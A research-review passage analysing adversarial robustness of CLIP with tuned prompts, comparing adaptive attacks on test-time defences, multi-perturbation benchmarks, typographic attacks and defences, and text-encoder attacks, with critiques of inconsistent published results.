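The numbers are better explained by a weak adaptive attack. The defence-aware attack leaves accuracy two points higher than PGD does, even though an attacker who knows about the defence can still run PGD. The attack also seems to be the existing DI attack, since its scores match those *TAME* reports for TAPT under DI on all 11 datasets. DI was slightly weaker than PGD even against undefended CLIP.

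Accounting for the alignment loss, by contrast, made the attack stronger. The white-box attack leaves less accuracy than PGD on every dataset, although the average difference is only 1.8 points. It converges slowly, so more steps might lower the score further. The description of the attack does not include the entropy term, the choice of views or the prompt update, and the entropy term is the part of TAPT's loss that helps most on its own. The 46.3% is therefore the figure to report for TAPT, as an upper estimate. *TAME* gives no adaptive result in its main evaluation.

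Whether an adaptive attack works can also depend on the weight given to its added loss. In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defend CLIP by editing the image encoder so that attacked images trigger a detector, then altering the images it flags. Their adaptive attack raises the classification loss while trying not to trigger the detector. On ImageNet, accuracy under this attack was 39.6% with no weight on the detector, 27.2% with a weight of 0.1, and 34.7% with a weight of 1. At the highest weight, the attack gave up too much of its main objective. A single badly chosen weight could likewise have made TAPT look several points more robust.

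### When attacked images are easier than clean ones

Three defences that do not change the prompt show what a stronger adaptive attack can do. TTC (test-time counterattack, 2025) adds its own small perturbation to the input, chosen to move the image vector as far as possible from its starting position. If an attack has pushed the vector into a wrong region, moving it away may help. ATAC flips and rotates the image, uses the resulting shifts in the image vector to estimate the direction of the attack, and corrects the vector directly. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) presents MAC, which counterattacks several random views of the image, more strongly for views that seem more corrupted, and averages the answers.

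Su and Balogh report that ATAC classifies 80.9% of attacked images correctly at 4/255, averaged over 13 datasets, but only 60.2% of clean ones. On CIFAR-100 the figures are 86.3% and 52.7%. A competent attacker would never do worse than leaving the image unchanged, so true robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. It also cannot rise with the attack budget, yet on six datasets ATAC's average increases from 81.4% at 4/255 to 88.7% at 127.5/255.

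Su and Balogh explain that ordinary PGD reveals the correct class, because it uses the true label to push the image vector directly away from that class, and ATAC estimates that direction and reverses it. They tested this with attacks that reveal less. ATAC's accuracy fell to 54.1% when PGD stopped as soon as CLIP made a mistake, to 37.5% when the attack ignored the labels, and to 35.4% when it aimed at a particular wrong class. All three attacks are no stronger than ordinary PGD against undefended CLIP, but they are much stronger against ATAC.

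The comparison with clean accuracy takes only one extra column, and it also reveals a problem in TAME's results. On FGVCAircraft with the B/16 encoder, TAME scores 17.4% on clean images, 18.7% under AutoAttack and 23.0% under CW, so both attacks caused fewer errors than leaving the images unchanged.

The adaptive attacks on ATAC and MAC run the whole defence at every step. The more successful attack on ATAC, Lure, applies the correction and maximises the loss of the final prediction, averaged over random transformations. According to the supplement to *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, MAC's adaptive attack generates the views, applies the counterattack, and raises the loss of the combined prediction, using the identity as the BPDA substitute.

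| Defence | Budget | Datasets | Ordinary PGD | Strongest adaptive attack reported | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 4/255 | 6 | 76.7 | 7.2 | 91% |
| TTC | 4/255 | 6 | 16.5 | 1.3 | 92% |
| MAC | 4/255 | 10 | 45.2 | 17.5 | 61% |
| *Backdoor as Probe* | 1/255 | 1 | 39.6 | 27.2 | 31% |
| TAPT | 1/255 | 11 | 48.1 | 46.3 | 4% |

TAPT loses by far the smallest share. The smaller budget may explain part of this, but the attack on TAPT is also the only one in the table that Wang and colleagues describe without a step for handling the random views or the hard selection.

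MAC's results show that the number of ordinary attacks matters little. Its accuracy is 45.2% under PGD, 47.5% under CW and 47.4% under AutoAttack, so it appears both robust and consistent across these three. DI anticipates random views by preparing an image to survive resizing and padding, and it was more informative than the other three attacks together. It lowers MAC's accuracy to 21.3%, close to the adaptive result of 17.5%. In the same tests, R-TPT falls from 37.5% under PGD to 20.8% under DI. These results contrast with TAPT's DI result at 1/255, which suggests that the TAPT test is worth repeating at a larger budget.

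Kim and Um also test the other defences against the MAC-adaptive attack, under which R-TPT scores 36.2%. That attack was designed around MAC, so the result does not show that R-TPT is more robust than MAC. Liu and colleagues' EOT-PGD, which did account for R-TPT's random views, left R-TPT with roughly 17% on DTD at only 1/255, where *TAME* has 26.4% under ordinary PGD with the same type of encoder. MAC scores higher than R-TPT under all the ordinary attacks and lower under the MAC-adaptive one, but neither ranking shows which is better when each faces its own worst attack.

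### One defence, several published scores

Even without adaptive attacks, results for the same defence differ between papers. Su and Balogh report results for R-TPT and TTC with the B/32 encoder at 4/255, and so do Kim and Um. The averages below cover the eight datasets that both papers use.

| Defence | Su and Balogh, 10-step PGD | Kim and Um, 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| R-TPT | 30.8 | 36.1 |
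| TTC | 17.1 | 7.1 |

R-TPT's lead is 14 points in one paper and 29 in the other. TTC does worse against the longer attack, as expected, but R-TPT does better. On Oxford Pets, R-TPT's clean accuracy is 84.5% in both papers, but its robust accuracy is 44.2% against the 10-step attack and 56.5% against the 100-step attack. This may be because a longer attack fits the peculiarities of fixed CLIP more closely and so transfers less well to cropped views, the problem RAP was designed to avoid. Differences in image processing or random views could also contribute.

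TTC's results are also sensitive to its own settings, so a single figure for it means little without the counterattack's budget. With the L/14 encoder, Kim and Um found robust accuracies of 4.6%, 0.8% and 25.8% at budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255.

Whether AutoAttack or PGD lowers R-TPT's accuracy more can depend on the version of AutoAttack. In Kim and Um's tests, R-TPT scores 43.4% under standard AutoAttack, six points above its PGD result. *Backdoor as Probe* uses only the targeted APGD part of AutoAttack, and R-TPT scores below its PGD result in all four groups of datasets, by up to eight points. This may be because perturbations towards a specific wrong class carry over better to R-TPT's augmented views of the image than perturbations away from the true class.

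Papers that use similar settings can report similar averages. With the B/16 encoder at 1/255, R-TPT's PGD accuracy on ten shared datasets averages about 49% in both *TAME* and *Backdoor as Probe*. On individual datasets, the two papers' results differ by up to six points, and neither paper's are always higher.

Some differences between reported scores are probably mistakes. In Sheng and colleagues' tables, every method, and even undefended CLIP, has the same accuracy on FGVCAircraft with and without an attack, so the attack was almost certainly never applied to that dataset. In Kim and Um's table for the L/14 encoder, R-TPT's score on FGVCAircraft is 17.2% instead of 31.7%, which reduces its average over eight datasets from 51.4% to 49.6%. The other seven scores match Sheng and colleagues' to the decimal, so they were probably copied and do not independently confirm those results.

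The attack budget affects the ranking most. At 1/255 on B/16, TAPT and R-TPT are within a point of each other under PGD, and TAME leads both. At 4/255, Kim and Um measured 12.3% for TAPT and 37.5% for R-TPT over ten datasets, even though TAPT ran on the B/16 encoder and R-TPT on the usually weaker B/32. TAME's own average at 4/255 is 18.3% with one adjustment step and 28.8% with four. Sheng and colleagues report 41.2% for R-TPT on B/16, over eight datasets including the faulty one. R-TPT would therefore probably rank first of the three under PGD at 4/255.

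## Benchmarks that cover many kinds of perturbation

Nearly all the attacks used to test tuned prompts make faint changes across the whole image, with a limit on how much each pixel can change. An attacker could also bend an object's outline, shift its colours, or write a misleading word next to it. Tests that cover such varied changes often find that robustness differs widely between them, but most of these tests used other classifiers, not CLIP with adversarially tuned prompts.

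### Nine kinds of change in one benchmark

Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models for MultiRobustBench, using nine attack types at 20 strengths each. The benchmark dates from 2023, so its rankings cover the defences of that time.

Three of the attack types add noise limited by the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ distance. StAdv and elastic attacks move pixels by small distances. ReColor maps the image's colours to slightly different ones, and two JPEG attacks alter the image in its compressed form. The last type limits the LPIPS distance, which compares a trained network's internal responses to the original and altered images and matches human perception better than pixel distances do.

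Dai and colleagues rank 16 models by competitiveness ratio, which is a model's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the accuracy of a reference model trained against that attack. The highest average ratio is 67.76, but the highest worst-case ratio is 3.30. The three models with the highest worst-case ratios rank fourth to sixth by average ratio and have the lowest clean accuracies of the 16, at about 72%.

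A ratio of 3.30 means an accuracy of at most 3.3%, since the reference model cannot exceed 100%. Random guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10's ten classes. In their later position paper, Dai and colleagues give 3.3% as the accuracy itself, which slightly overstates it. The order of the top two models is also uncertain. The second has a ratio of 3.04, and if the same attack is the worst for both, they differ by at most 26 of 10,000 test images, or about one standard error.

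None of the models had trained on more than a small part of the suite. There are 181 conditions, counting unaltered images as one, and the model with the best average had trained on perturbations covering 16 of them. A prompt tuned at 4/255 per pixel, as in APT, would cover four of the 181.

Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist. The highest average ratio for any model was 38.48 under elastic attacks and 50.35 under StAdv. The models with these two results ranked seventh and sixth overall, and the seventh-ranked model had been trained only against per-pixel noise.

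In separate experiments, Dai and colleagues found that longer adversarial training raised the average ratio but lowered the worst-case ratio. Elastic attacks, one of the nine attack types, caused the entire fall. The worst-case ratio rose for each of the other eight, so longer training would not have looked harmful in the worst case if elastic attacks had been left out.

A million synthetic training images raised the average ratio but made little difference to the worst case. Dai and colleagues call the resulting average of 69.14 the best so far. However, they used weaker attacks in this experiment than for the leaderboard and say the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

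The benchmark also has a measure of unevenness, the stability constant. Let $a_P$ be a model's accuracy under attack $P$, and let $s_P$ be the error of the reference model trained against $P$, which serves as a measure of the attack's difficulty. The constant is

$$\mathrm{SC} = \max_{P,\,Q}\; \frac{|a_P-a_Q|}{|s_P-s_Q|},$$

where $P$ is an attack covered in training, $Q$ is any other attack, and their difficulties differ by at most three percentage points. A low value should mean that accuracy changes little between equally difficult attacks.

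In practice, the denominator can be close to zero. The model ranked first on the worst case has a constant of 4,947, which could come from a 49-point accuracy gap between two attacks whose difficulties differ by 0.01 points. The third-ranked model has a constant of 1.75, but it was trained without adversarial attacks, so only unaltered images count as covered, which leaves few pairs to compare. The ratios for each attack type are easier to interpret.

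The benchmark accepts only models with a deterministic forward pass, nonzero gradients and no optimisation during inference. This excludes test-time prompt tuning, which optimises during inference, and CLBP, which uses random views. A fixed prompt such as APT's would meet these conditions, but the leaderboard covers only CIFAR-10, and Dai and colleagues say that running the suite on large datasets such as ImageNet would take a great deal of computation.

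### Overlap between failures under different norms

Maini and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against attacks defined by one or more of three distance measures, then attacked each classifier under all three. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), combines the three measures in a single training attack. At each step, the attack tries the best move under each measure and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, with the mean taken over the three separate results.

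| Trained against | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | Mean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 50.7 | 57.3 | 16.0 | 41.3 | 15.6 |
| $\ell_2$ only | 28.3 | 61.6 | 46.6 | 45.5 | 27.5 |
| The most damaging of the three for each image | 44.9 | 61.7 | 39.4 | 48.7 | 34.9 |
| All three attacks on each image | 42.5 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 53.8 | 40.6 |
| MSD | 48.0 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 55.1 | 47.0 |

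MSD's failures under the three kinds of attack overlap heavily. Its union accuracy is one point below its lowest single accuracy, so the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks together broke only 1% of test images beyond those the $\ell_\infty$ attacks broke. MSD classifies 81.1% of unaltered images correctly, and if the three kinds of attack had succeeded independently on those images, its union accuracy would have been about 25% instead of 47%. The overlap is smaller for the model trained on the most damaging attack for each image, whose union accuracy is 4.5 points below its lowest single accuracy.

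The five models rank in the same order by mean accuracy and by union accuracy, but the gaps between them are very different. The model trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks has three quarters of MSD's mean accuracy but a third of its union accuracy. Maini and colleagues tested on 1,000 images, so each score has a standard error of at most 1.6 points, which is far too small to explain that difference.

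The $\ell_\infty$-only model is the most relevant to tuned prompts because APT and most of its successors also train only against per-pixel attacks. It has the highest $\ell_\infty$ accuracy of the five models and the lowest union accuracy. The gap is even larger on MNIST, where its accuracy is 90.3% under $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 4.2% under $\ell_1$ attacks. However, training changed all the weights in these networks, so the drop may differ in size for a prompt tuned on a fixed encoder.

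### Whether robustness to one kind of change predicts another

Because defenders cannot train against attacks that have not been invented yet, Kang and colleagues built ImageNet-UA, a suite of attacks not used in a defence's training, and designed four new attacks for it. They found that existing defences gave little robustness to these unforeseen attacks, and concluded that $\ell_\infty$ tests cover only a narrow part of robustness.

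Lin Li, who led the work on APT, also led a much larger study of this problem, *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023). *OODRobustBench* tests models either with 23 kinds of change to the test images or with the original images and six kinds of attack not used in training. On the project page, Li and colleagues report an almost perfect linear relation between robustness on the usual test and robustness after a shift across 706 models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

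These results are compatible with those of Kang and colleagues because a strong correlation does not imply high accuracy. If every model kept half its robust accuracy under a new attack, the usual and new scores would correlate perfectly, but a model with 50% on the usual test would have only 25% on the new one. *OODRobustBench* reports both a strong correlation and poor generalisation.

Models can also depart from the trend. Li and colleagues found that some training schemes gave much higher robustness to unforeseen attacks while keeping robustness high on the usual test. Extra data, data augmentation, newer architectures and some forms of regularisation improved robustness under shifts.

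A trend across hundreds of varied models is also a poor basis for ranking two defences that are nearly equal, such as APT and AMPT, because small deviations from the trend could reverse their order under a new kind of attack.

Training a model to be similarly robust to different attacks may also help against attacks it wasn't trained on. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (Ibrahim, 2023) describes a method that treats each attack type as a separate domain and encourages similar robustness across the training attacks. On CIFAR-10, it reached 23.5% accuracy against ensembles of attacks, compared with 16.9% for the best earlier method, and it also did better on attack families that appeared only at test time. Adversarial prompt tuning could use the same idea, since the training loss can combine several kinds of attack even when only the prompt changes.

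### Misleading text in the image

CLIP learned from captions and can read words in pictures, which gives it an unusual weakness to typographic attacks, where someone adds text to the image that names the wrong class. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) shows a dog with a yellow tag that reads "mouse", which CLIP classifies as a mouse. The attacker needs no gradients or other access to the model and does not have to hide the change.

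Their defence, Defense-Prefix, is also a tuned prompt. It learns a single word vector, [DP], and inserts it before the class name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog". The rest of the template and both encoders stay unchanged. The same vector works for every class, so it can be used on new datasets without retraining.

Azuma and Matsui trained the vector on 100 ImageNet classes, adding a wrong class name to each picture. The loss for an original image $x$ and its altered copy $\tilde x$ is

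$$L = -\log p^{\mathrm{DP}}_y(\tilde x) + 3\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p^{\mathrm{DP}}(x)\big),$$

where $p$ and $p^{\mathrm{DP}}$ are the class probabilities without and with the prefix. The first term rewards the right answer despite the misleading word. The second keeps predictions on the original image close to ordinary CLIP's, and without it, clean accuracy fell from 60.9% to 55.4%. Unlike APT's training attack, the wrong words are random and do not respond to the current prefix.

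The experiments compared Defense-Prefix with two defences that modify CLIP. Materzyńska and colleagues' 2022 method adds a learned linear layer after the encoders. PAINT, also from 2022, mixes the weights of the original image encoder with those of one fine-tuned on typographic attacks. The results below are for the B/32 encoder. Ten of the thirteen datasets are synthetic, with text added by software, and the other three consist of photographs of objects with written labels.

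| Defence | No attack | Synthetic text, 10 datasets | Photographed text, 3 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 34.6 | 46.8 |
| Materzyńska and colleagues | 49.5 | 37.4 | 63.6 |
| PAINT | 59.6 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9 | 44.2 | 64.5 |

Of the three defences, PAINT is clearly the best on synthetic text and the worst on photographed text, so the overall winner depends on how the results are weighted. Azuma and Matsui weight the two groups equally, which puts Defense-Prefix ahead of PAINT by 54.4% to 52.5%. Weighting each of the 13 datasets equally puts PAINT ahead by 51.1% to 48.9%.

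Defense-Prefix's lead over Materzyńska and colleagues' linear layer on photographs also depends on how the datasets are weighted. The three photographic datasets have 171, 110 and 1,000 images. Converting the percentages back to counts gives 773 correct answers for Defense-Prefix and 770 for the linear layer, so the two are effectively tied on these photographs, although Defense-Prefix loses far less accuracy on unaltered images.

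### Newer typographic defences

More recent methods change how CLIP's image encoder processes written words. The encoder's many attention heads pass information between parts of the image and into the vector used for classification. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) rank these heads by how much attention they give to areas with text. They then switch off heads one by one, keeping a change only if it improves accuracy on attacked images, and stop before accuracy on clean images falls by a percentage point. They switch off at most about a tenth of the heads.

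Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, sample random directions in each head's output and measure how strongly text areas contribute to them. This lets them select heads without the step-by-step search. In heads that score unusually high, they stop information from passing from image patches into the classification vector. The selection uses 1,280 images and takes less than a minute.

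The comparison on the L/14 encoder shows how little a mean can reveal. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT are sets of photographs (the last is named after the defence), and IN-100-Text contains ImageNet pictures with realistic text added by an image-editing model. The mean covers only the three photographic sets because one IN-100-Text result is missing.

| Defence | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | IN-100-Text | Mean of first three |
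|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 51.7 | 61.2 | 58.2 | 55.8 |
| Defense-Prefix | 62.9 | 77.2 | 71.8 | 71.6 | 70.6 |
| Dyslexify, searched with 1,280 images | 66.6 | 68.9 | 72.8 | 74.4 | 69.4 |
| Dyslexify, searched with all of ImageNet-100 | 71.0 | 60.6 | 76.4 | – | 69.3 |
| Concept localization | 68.9 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 74.9 | 68.7 |

The four defended models have mean scores within two points of each other, but their scores on Disentangling range from 60.6% to 77.2%. Defense-Prefix scores best on Disentangling and worst on RTA-100. All the attacks in the table are of one kind, so robustness can vary widely even within a narrowly defined family. The differences on PAINT are less reliable because it has only about 110 images, so a score of 70% has a standard error of more than four points.

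The ranking is clearer on the other four encoders, where concept localization has the highest accuracy in 15 of 16 comparisons. On the H/14 encoder, it raises accuracy on RTA-100 from 53.4% to 76.2%. Liu and colleagues also report how often CLIP predicts the written word, and this rate falls from 42.0% to 14.4%. The measure separates errors caused by the text from ordinary misclassifications.

All these scores probably overestimate worst-case accuracy, because each test image contains one misleading word chosen without regard to the defence. An attacker could try every wrong class name in several fonts and positions, and keep whichever version fooled the classifier. This search needs only the classifier's answers, and like Square Attack it uses no gradients. The fact that typographic attacks are not differentiable therefore doesn't rule out an adaptive evaluation, contrary to what Hufe and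 colleagues say.

### Changes to the text input

CLIP's text encoder can also be attacked. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether hardening one encoder protects the other. For images, they ran the two APGD attacks on ImageNet at a budget of 2/255. For text, they had CLIP sort news articles by topic after an attacker had changed a single character. The results below are for the L/14 model.

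| Hardened encoder | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, attacked | News, no attack | News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4 | 0.0 | 74.4 | 44.7 |
| Image | 74.7 | 47.6 | 78.7 | 44.5 |
| Text | 73.4 | 0.0 | 73.9 | 60.1 |
| Both | 72.6 | 46.0 | 78.0 | 63.2 |

In this experiment, robustness to image attacks gives no indication of robustness to text attacks, or vice versa. Hardening the image encoder raises accuracy under image attack by almost 48 points but does not improve accuracy under text attack. Hardening the text encoder raises accuracy under text attack by 15 points but leaves image robustness at zero.

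LEAF, a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues for hardening the text encoder, trains the encoder to give an altered sentence nearly the same vector as the original. To find a damaging alteration quickly, LEAF tries a space in each of 50 randomly chosen positions, keeps the position where the space raises the loss most, and then tries 50 random characters there. It excludes changes that create new English words. Without this restriction, training reduced clean ImageNet accuracy to 65.5%, because a one-letter change can turn a word into another with a different meaning.

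Text attacks matter when outsiders write the text, as in image search. With the ordinary L/14 model, the right image came first for 49.1% of unaltered queries and 30.7% after an attacker changed two characters. With the hardened model, the share fell from 48.7% to 40.2%.

When an image classifier uses a tuned prompt, the defender normally writes the prompt and the attacker supplies only the picture. A low score under text attacks would then be irrelevant to the classifier's users, unless the service lets users enter their own class names. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test attacks that alter image and text together, and warn that such attacks might still succeed against a model with both encoders hardened.

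### What remains untested for tuned prompts

APT has results for faint noise but not for misleading text. Azuma and Matsui say that Defense-Prefix addresses only typographic attacks, which use misleading text, though they believe it could work against other attacks. The results described so far for AMPT, FAP, NAP-Tuning and AdvPT do not cover patches, spatial changes or typographic attacks, and they do not systematically compare distance measures. The spread of these prompts' robustness across such attack families is therefore unmeasured.

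The robust backbone is unlikely to close this gap by itself. TeCoA's training covers only slight changes in pixel values, but a black letter on a white label can change a pixel by 255 levels. Spatial attacks can also greatly change individual pixels near edges.

Still, a prompt may defend better against written text than against noise. Defense-Prefix works on an ordinary encoder, where APT fails. This may be because a written word moves the image vector in a fairly predictable direction, towards the text vector for that word, and a prompt can learn to discount this direction. A PGD attacker can choose a new direction for each image and each prompt. It is hard to predict whether a prompt trained on noise learns anything useful about written words.

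The typographic test would take very little compute. RTA-100 has 1,000 photographs that already contain the attack, so evaluating a prompt takes 1,000 passes through the image encoder. PGD with 100 steps would need 100,000 forward and backward passes for the same number of images. The test would suit APT's shared context, which accepts new class names, and Defense-Prefix on the same backbone would be a natural comparison. Running PGD on both prompts would then show whether either defence helps against the attack the other was designed to resist.

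### Whether a broad suite answers a real question

One objection to broad suites is that they combine threats no single user faces. A phone app that identifies plants from live photographs may encounter labels and stickers, but an attacker can rarely control every pixel the camera records. On a website that accepts uploaded files, an attacker can change any pixel before uploading. An average over noise, stickers, colour shifts and elastic distortion doesn't measure robustness in either case, and the worst result may come from an attack that is irrelevant to both.

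MultiRobustBench lends some support to this objection, since elastic attacks alone reversed its conclusion about longer training. A different choice of attacks could also have changed its ranking. Dai and colleagues left out rotation, brightness changes, fog and snow, in some cases because those attacks were much weaker than others in the suite.

A narrow suite also weights some threats over others. Testing only per-pixel noise gives every other threat a weight of zero, and few papers on tuned prompts argue that their users face only such noise. It is better to state the threat first and derive the suite from it. For example, Hufe and colleagues added misleading text to skin images and found that it lowered a CLIP-based melanoma classifier's accuracy by up to 22 points. The defence Dyslexify restored up to 19.3 points. For that use, a test with misleading text is more informative than a general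 robustness score.

The framework behind MultiRobustBench can set a separate error limit for each attack, and a model passes only if it stays within all of them. A clinic could demand high accuracy with misleading labels, accept lower accuracy under per-pixel noise and leave out elastic distortion. Strong results on one attack cannot compensate for failure on another, as they can in a weighted mean. A public benchmark can also avoid pooling results by publishing separate rankings, as *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) does for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, so users can consult the one that fits their case.

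A stated threat can become outdated when attackers find a new method. In their position paper, Dai and colleagues doubt that one model can resist all current and future attacks, and argue that defences should also be quick to update. Under their definition of adversarial resilience, a defence keeps its accuracy on clean images and under known attacks, has some robustness to a new attack when it first appears, and recovers within a set time.

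Tuned prompts might suit this approach because an update replaces only a small set of vectors and leaves the encoders unchanged. The update would still have to protect against new attacks without weakening the prompt against older ones. To test this directly, researchers could tune a prompt on per-pixel noise, introduce typographic attacks, and measure how long re-tuning takes and how much robustness to per-pixel noise remains.
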